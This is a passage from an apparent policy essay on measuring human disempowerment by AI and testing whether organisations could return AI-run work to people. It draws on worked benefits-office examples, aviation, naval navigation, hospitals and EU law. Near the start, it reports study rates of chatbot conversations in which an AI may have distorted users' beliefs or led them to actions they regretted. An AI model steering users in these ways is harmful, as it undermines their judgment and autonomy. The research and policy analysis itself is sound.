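| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 |
| User in a very vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| Strong emotional attachment to the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance on the AI for daily life | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as a supreme authority | 1 in 3,900 |

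The last four are "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but tended to accompany it. Mild potential for disempowerment was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations in each category. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the total.

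The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message the AI had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people may never return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

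Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because people changed how they use AI, or because of a change in who leaves ratings or what they rate.

The rates of severe cases are uncertain because severe cases are rare. More than 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is a large error on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for distorted beliefs, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the severe ratings in that category. The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so a hundred severe conversations could come from a hundred users or from five.

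Even perfect ratings would be little evidence of whether society could reverse disempowerment. Consumer chats don't show whether a ministry could replace its software, whether soldiers could refuse an order, or who controls a company's board. The study also deliberately separates disempowerment from lost skills, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS doesn't count as disempowered. The category closest to reversibility is severe reliance, which covers users who cannot function without AI, but a single transcript can't show whether they would recover after a month without it.

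### Why adoption figures can mislead

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost any influence that matters, and many people would welcome the change. Boudreaux told RAND that AI had in many ways increased his own agency, because he could now build apps and simulations. He also lays out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he'll tend to accept whatever it gives him. An adoption survey would count both building apps and accepting a model's answers as AI use, without distinguishing between them.

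In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) proposes tracking workers through five stages of AI adoption, the last of which is "Embed". A manager who has paid for the software would count a team at this stage as a success, but that team would also find it hardest to stop using AI, which is a warning sign for reversibility. Young cites data from the workplace-monitoring company ActivTrak in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Only about 2% of users had AI consistently embedded in their work. These figures suggest that most office workers could still manage without AI, but the monitoring software records only time, not the importance of the decisions that managers delegate to AI, which can take as little as five minutes to hand over.

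The post recommends combining adoption figures with interviews and other studies of how people use AI in a particular job. It also suggests asking whether these people can predict what the system will do. An artist who can produce the picture they have in mind has more power than one who keeps generating pictures until a good one appears, even if both use AI all day.

It also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, which looks like a weaker indicator. In Anthropic's data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more positively than usual. Ratings fell below normal when users seemed to regret what they had done, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them remained satisfied.

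Loss of skill can be measured directly. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) defines a "drift rate" as the change in people's performance without AI, divided by the time between tests. If accountants working without AI get 80% of test cases right today and 74% in two years, their drift rate is −3 percentage points a year. So far the measure has appeared only in a simulation. It would also need to be reported with a headcount. If a profession shrank from 1,000 people to 200 and those who remained were as skilled as before, the drift rate would be zero, but the profession could do only a fifth of the work.

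### When an indicator becomes a target

Once an indicator has consequences, people have a reason to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. In the Cultural Human Influence Index, for example, oversight counts as meaningful only if the people in charge override the AI often enough. An editor who has to override 5% of recommendations can swap a few unimportant headlines each day and leave the front page to the software. A rule that requires human participation creates a similar temptation to pay people to sign forms.

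The score in *When Not to Automate* is open to the same problem. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues recognise that an organisation could adjust the weights and thresholds to justify cutting costs, so they require every change to have a date and a named approver. But it would be easier to adjust the inputs. The manager who wants to automate a department may also estimate the cost of bringing the staff back, and nobody will check that estimate unless the organisation tries to rehire them.

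Indicators are harder to game if the people being assessed neither supply the data nor know when the test will come. Planted errors chosen by an outside body and unannounced exercises in which staff work without AI both meet this standard. They cost more than a survey, which is partly why there are so few measurements.

### What data exist

The indicators with the most data in 2026 say almost nothing about the three conditions for going back: skills, authority and an acceptable cost.

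| Indicator | What it measures | Data in 2026? | Latest reading | Condition it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Use | Yes, from the US Census Bureau | 24.6% of US firms, early October 2026 | None |
| Time spent in AI tools (Young) | Use | Yes, for monitored workplaces | 57% of AI users spend under 1% of working hours in them | None |
| Labour's share of income | Influence | Yes, official statistics | About 60% in the US over the long run | None directly |
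| AI's share of GDP | Use and influence | No | None | None |
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs (Anthropic) | Influence over individuals | One week at one company | 1 in 1,300 conversations, December 2025 | None |
| Severe reliance on a chatbot (Anthropic) | Individual dependence | One week at one company | 1 in 2,500 conversations, December 2025 | Skills, weakly |
| Overriding or contesting AI (Sahoo) | Influence | No regular series | In one experiment, analysts followed the AI's preference 86% of the time | Authority, weakly |
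| Planted errors caught (*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*) | Influence | No regular series | None | Skills |
| Decisive coalitions made up only of people (Moon and Boudreaux) | Influence | Not collected, but often possible from public rules | None | Authority |
| AI Power Disparity Index (Kim and colleagues) | Influence between human groups | No | None | Authority and cost, in part |
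| Cultural Human Influence Index (Sahoo) | Use and influence | No | None | None |
| Performance without AI over time (Di Santi and Florida) | Difficulty of going back | A few studies | Experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it | Skills |
| Cost of restoring human oversight (Rodríguez Arias and colleagues) | Difficulty of going back | Stylised examples only | None | Acceptable cost |
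| Reversibility capacity (Moon and Boudreaux) | Difficulty of going back | No | None | Skills, and authority in part |

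## Testing and preserving the ability to go back

The most direct way to find out whether people could manage without an AI system is to take it away for a while and see whether they can carry on. Such a withdrawal test has five steps:

1. Choose one function, such as deciding benefit claims, and list the other services that rely on it.
2. Set the minimum acceptable service, in both quantity and quality, and the longest time people could tolerate anything less.
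3. Hand the work to people, without warning if that is safe. The AI can keep running in the background so that someone can catch dangerous mistakes, but those doing the work must not see its answers.
4. Record how long people take to reach the minimum service (the restoration time), how good their work is and how many of them it takes.
5. Repeat the test every year or two, because staff leave.

The minimum should be a level of service the public could accept. If the office sets it at the AI's level, people will fail whenever the AI is better than they are, even if they could run an adequate service.

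### A test in a benefits office

Suppose a regional office uses AI to decide 1,000 benefit claims a day. It sets the minimum service at 800 decisions a day, with outside reviewers finding no more than 5% wrong. To limit any harm from the test, the office withdraws the AI from only one of its ten districts, where the minimum is 80 decisions a day. Managers expect each caseworker to decide ten claims a day, so the test uses eight caseworkers. An auditor picks them at random because managers might choose their best.

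On the first day, the eight caseworkers decide only 30 claims, because some of them can no longer open the files and the printed guidance is out of date. With two more, the district reaches 80 decisions a day in the third week, but 9% are wrong. The error rate doesn't fall to 5% until the end of the fifth week. The restoration time is therefore five weeks, and the whole office would need 100 caseworkers rather than the 80 it planned for.

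An emergency fund can make provisional payments to claimants for 12 weeks, which is the longest tolerable interruption. With 100 experienced caseworkers, restoration takes 5 weeks, so the ratio of restoration time to tolerable interruption is 5/12, or 0.42. The office passes if the ratio is at most 1.

If some of the 100 have left, the office has to train replacements. Suppose the remaining caseworkers need five weeks to get back up to standard, after which each can train two newcomers at a time in six weeks. With *S* experienced caseworkers, the restoration time in weeks is

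R = 5 + 6 × (100 − S)/(2S)

with the fraction rounded up to a whole number of training rounds.

| Experienced caseworkers | Training rounds | Restoration time | Ratio to 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5 weeks | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1 | 11 weeks | 0.92 |
| 25 | 2 | 17 weeks | 1.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 29 weeks | 2.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 53 weeks | 4.4 |

The office needs at least 34 experienced caseworkers to pass. If a tenth of its experienced caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them, the restoration time stays at 11 weeks for ten years and then jumps to 17. Real training rounds would overlap, so the jump would be less abrupt, but an office that reported only its restoration time could still get very little warning. It should also report how many experienced staff it has.

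A ratio above 1 doesn't mean the office has passed a point of no return. With 12 caseworkers, it could still go back in 29 weeks if the government enlarged the emergency fund.

### Manual flying

Airlines have decades of experience with pilots who must be ready to take over from automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013), after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low. EASA (2013), the European regulator, made similar recommendations and stated that they were not mandatory.

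Three years later, auditors found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had followed its advice. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time but had no way to find out how often pilots flew manually, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The audit also cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots needed 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standards but averaged between 2.4, for holding patterns, and 3.2, for take-offs. New satellite-guided routes were also leaving pilots fewer chances to practise manual flying.

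In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA asked airlines to assess manual flying as well as teach it. It also wanted them to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals, and potentially entire flights, by hand at least periodically. By then the FAA had added several manual manoeuvres to its required training. One was flying without reliable airspeed readings, a problem that most of the pilots tested by Casner and colleagues had failed to handle.

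Under this guidance, practice on real flights remained voluntary, and the captain decided case by case. That is sensible for safety, but it probably means pilots practise mostly in good weather and light traffic, so they need simulators for harder conditions. The FAA also warned airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without scientific evidence for the number, and nobody has that evidence for most work that AI is taking over.

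### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy deliberately stopped teaching celestial navigation and later brought it back. The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998 because the Global Positioning System (GPS) had made the skill seem outdated, and the Navy ended all remaining training in 2006. Lessons for ship navigators resumed in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015, according to AP's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The main reason for bringing the training back was fear of cyberattacks. An instructor told AP that relying on computers left "no backup".

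According to *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Academy's first lessons in celestial navigation were only three hours of slides, homework and tests on basic principles, although many students also saw the techniques used on summer training cruises. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, pointed out that the syllabus did not teach a celestial navigator's core work. A government that checked only whether the subject was on the curriculum would have wrongly concluded that the skill had been restored.

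The return was easier because the Academy had kept its sextants, the instruments for measuring the angles of stars, and because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject and shared its materials. A group of retired navigators had also tried to preserve the skill by keeping in touch with people who had taught it, but the group disbanded in 2002, and its founder told AP that the old navigators had all died. Keeping in touch with experts is a poor way to preserve a skill unless they train successors.

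The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that by summer 2026 the Navy required ships on open-ocean transits to practise celestial navigation. It had also lengthened its course for navigators, which covers much more than celestial navigation, from five weeks to seven. An instructor says that former students boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS, which is encouraging, but this is an anecdote from someone who runs the course, not a test result. The recovery had taken about 15 years from the first resumed lessons. GPS kept working during that time, so the Navy was in no hurry, and commanders had full authority to order the training.

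### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals prepare for computer failures with downtime procedures, which tell staff how to work from paper forms and printed records and how to enter everything into the computer afterwards. US health privacy rules require hospitals to have a plan for operating in an emergency. The federal SAFER guides for electronic records have recommended keeping enough paper forms for at least eight hours and holding an unannounced drill every year.

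Staff may not follow a procedure even when one exists. In a 2018 study, Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of patient safety incidents during computer downtime. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none. Only 28% indicated that staff had carried out the procedures successfully. Incident reports overrepresent cases in which something went wrong, so these figures don't show how often the procedures fail in general. Eight hours of paper would also have been far too little for the Irish hospitals that lost their computers in 2021.

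The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers longer withdrawals. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business, breaking regulations or harming service to clients. They must also document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically.

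This is close to a legal duty to stay reversible, but it requires firms to be able to leave a supplier, not to be able to stop using the technology. A firm may plan to bring the work back in-house or to move it to another supplier. A bank that replaced its loan officers with one company's AI could therefore plan to switch to another company's AI, even if it could no longer assess loans by hand. Firms don't normally publish their exit tests, so outsiders can't tell how well the plans would work.

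### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, or stop it in a safe state. Under its text of *Article 26*, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

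Neither article requires anyone to show that people could do the work once the system has stopped. The benefits office could train a few overseers to spot faults and press the stop button, yet employ no one able to take over the 1,000 daily claims. But Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend a system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk. An office with no caseworkers would then have to choose between breaking that rule and leaving claimants without decisions.

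These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date.

### Keeping people in practice

Testing can reveal that people are losing the ability to take over, but it doesn't preserve that ability. One proposal for preserving it is to permanently reserve a share of real work for people. Simulations in *The enrichment paradox* suggest that a 20% share would preserve some skill, though the results are too uncertain to justify a legal minimum.

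How an office divides the reserved work among its staff may matter as much as how much work it reserves. If the benefits office reserves 10% of its claims, people decide 100 a day, which is full-time work for about 13 caseworkers. If only those 13 stay in practice, the office would need four rounds of training, or 24 weeks, to return to human work, even if they needed no refresher. If 50 caseworkers instead spend a quarter of their time on claims, one six-week round is enough. The office would have to test whether a quarter of their time would keep them up to standard.

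The reserved claims would cost about €625,000 a year at €50,000 per full-time caseworker, or €2.50 for each claim the office receives. The office would also need other useful work for the 50 caseworkers on their remaining days. It should choose the reserved claims at random, since managers might otherwise send people only the easy ones. It should also include trainees among the caseworkers.

Such a reserve is an obvious target for budget cuts, because in a good year nobody needs it. The agency that was trying to relearn how to make Fogbank stopped work at its pilot plant for a year to pay for other programmes. A protected budget would prevent this if managers could not spend it on anything else and the law set a minimum number of trained staff as well as a sum of money. In the benefits office, that minimum would have to be well above 34.

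Regular audits of how well people work without AI could also change what they practise. The inspector general's report cites a group of aviation experts who wanted airlines to test how well pilots monitor their instruments, because they believed pilots would focus on the skills examiners assess. Audits would also supply numbers for the "reversibility capacity" that Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to benchmark.

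Margondai and colleagues propose a rule about responsibility that could support these measures. People who take over from an AI system would become fully responsible only once they had shown they could do the work. Until then, they would share responsibility with the system's developers, the organisations that deploy it and those who authorised its use. If courts adopted this rule, a company could no longer put all the blame on an unpractised employee it had told to take over, so it would have a stronger reason to pay for practice.

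### Cost, long withdrawals and work that people cannot do

A company that pays for drills and spare staff may lose business to one that doesn't. A government can prevent this at home by requiring the same of every firm, as the FAA does with simulator training, but it can't impose that requirement on firms abroad. Military rivalry can discourage practising without AI, but it can also encourage it. The US Navy teaches its crews to manage without GPS partly because an enemy might jam the signal, and armies that expect attacks on their AI systems have the same reason to train without them.

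A short drill is also a poor test of a long withdrawal, because staff can work overtime for a week and a hospital can postpone appointments. If the benefits office decided only 800 of its 1,000 daily claims, another 1,000 claims would pile up every working week. To go back permanently, it would need 125 caseworkers instead of 100. The office could learn much more by leaving one district without AI for a year or two, which would also test whether it could recruit and train people. But even that district could borrow experienced staff from the other nine. If the whole country gave up the system at once, every office would be looking for the same few trainers.

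People could not perform some functions at all, such as balancing an electricity grid that needs a new instruction every second. The realistic alternative is often an older, less efficient service. Above 29,000 feet, for example, aviation authorities have halved the vertical spacing between aircraft from 2,000 feet to 1,000, and airlines rely on autopilots to hold altitude that precisely. If pilots had to fly by hand there, controllers could restore the old spacing and accept fewer aircraft. A withdrawal test can measure whether people could run that reduced service. If even the reduced service would be intolerable, the objection stands, and a government should treat the decision to automate as possibly irreversible. A second AI system from another supplier would protect against a breakdown but would not return the work to people.

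### Ability without authority or leverage

A drill tests whether people can do the work, but it doesn't test whether anyone has the power to order them to take it back from the AI. The tax office that joined its neighbours' system by treaty might have kept 4,000 excellent assessors and passed a drill every year, yet had no right to leave. Part of this gap is easy to close. Lawyers can check who has the right to end a contract or treaty, and the minister who would have to order a real withdrawal can give the order for the test. The minister would learn more from a refusal than from obedience, because everyone involved knows that the AI will be back in a few weeks. A supplier or a general who tolerates a short exercise may still resist a permanent change.

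Reserving some work for people to keep them in practice also gives them little bargaining power. If people decide 10% of benefit claims and they all go on strike, AI would still decide the other 90%. A government could therefore keep enough trained people to replace its AI and still have little reason to listen to them. Drills can't fix this, because people would keep their leverage only by doing enough of the work for their refusal to matter. That would cost far more than keeping a reserve in practice.
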